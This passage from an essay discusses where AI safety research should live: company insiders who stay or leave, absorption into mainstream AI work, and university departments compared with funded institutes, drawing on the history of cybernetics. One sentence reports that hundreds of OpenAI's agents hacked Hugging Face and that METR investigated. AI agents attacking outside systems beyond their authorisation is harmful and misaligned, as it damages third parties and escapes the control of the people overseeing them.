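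Coxon said, in remarks that Bengio quotes from *Time*, that many of those who stayed had accepted the race as a fact and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. He meant this as criticism, but it is also a serious argument for staying. If the race will continue no matter who leaves, a company without cautious staff is likely to be more dangerous than one with some.

Some employees also speak out without leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be heading for disaster. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition for "pacing" the development of AI. A petition from staff probably worries a company more than one from strangers, because the company needs its staff.

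The firings at OpenAI show how fragile this freedom can be for employees without the tenure that protected von Foerster. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute with an employer, but if three experienced people misjudged which criticism was safe, other employees cannot be sure either.

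Their letter also makes a good argument against everyone leaving. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR investigated, and Korbak was its technical contact inside OpenAI. Outside investigators need insiders who understand the systems and want to help, and those insiders need an independent body that can publish what they find. Bengio's advice seems right for many individuals, especially those who feel their work no longer affects any decision, but it would work badly if everyone followed it.

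### Absorption as success

Some people would like AI safety to be absorbed into ordinary AI research. They see a separate field as a sign that most engineers still treat safety as somebody else's job. In their view, AI developers should all work to prevent dangerous behaviour, as bridge builders work to prevent collapse, rather than leave it to a small team. The survey that Alexander cites offers some support. Of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics, 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10 per cent or more.

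However, holding an opinion does not create a research post. If everyone surveyed answered the question, 72 per cent is about 1,140 people, slightly more than the whole field employed in 2025. Most of these respondents presumably went back to their usual research after the survey, as the Macy members did after their meetings.

The history of cybernetics suggests which parts of AI safety would survive if AI companies absorbed the field. Engineers kept Wiener's filter because it solved a problem they already had. They had no reason to keep his worries about bottle factories, and nobody's job required working on them. Similarly, AI companies will adopt methods that make a model follow instructions, since customers want that. They have much less reason to pay for research into whether they should slow down, or for tests that might stop a profitable release.

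Absorption would probably count as success for work on reliability and for much of the work on present models. It would be a poor outcome for questions where safety conflicts with a company's plans, because the researchers who study them need an employer that doesn't lose money when the answer is unwelcome.

### The case for and against departments

A university department could be that employer. Tenured staff can criticize a company without asking its permission, and a department can train students for decades, whatever happens to any one donor. It can also pay for work that yields no product. The history of American cybernetics strongly supports at least part of this case, because the field lost people and records when it had no university budget to keep them.

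The most common objection to new departments is that they take too long to produce researchers. If a university approved a department in 2027 and took its first doctoral students in 2028, those students would finish in about 2033. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any living person may exist within the next couple of years. Anyone who agrees with him will prefer a fellowship that produces a researcher in months. But such forecasts are uncertain, and a funder who expects a crisis in 2028 should still want people working on the problem in 2035, in case the crisis comes later or does not end quickly.

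Departments might also narrow AI safety research, since the cybernetics units that lasted were mostly the narrower ones. A department of AI safety would have to hire and promote people by their publications and tend to favour problems that a doctoral student can finish in a few years. Research that combines the study of politics, companies and machines would again have trouble finding a department to support it, although it may matter as much as another test of a model.

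AI safety departments would also lack access to the newest models, and they could close, as Reading's did, if too few students applied. Universities could avoid some of these problems by adding chairs in the subject to existing departments of computer science, law and public policy. Students would then have a supervisor and a recognized degree, and the university would not have to defend a new department each time it cut its budget.

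Research institutes with long-term public money, like the one in Tübingen, seem a better model for work that companies have little reason to fund. LawZero comes closer to this than most AI safety organizations, but its $200 million will run out.
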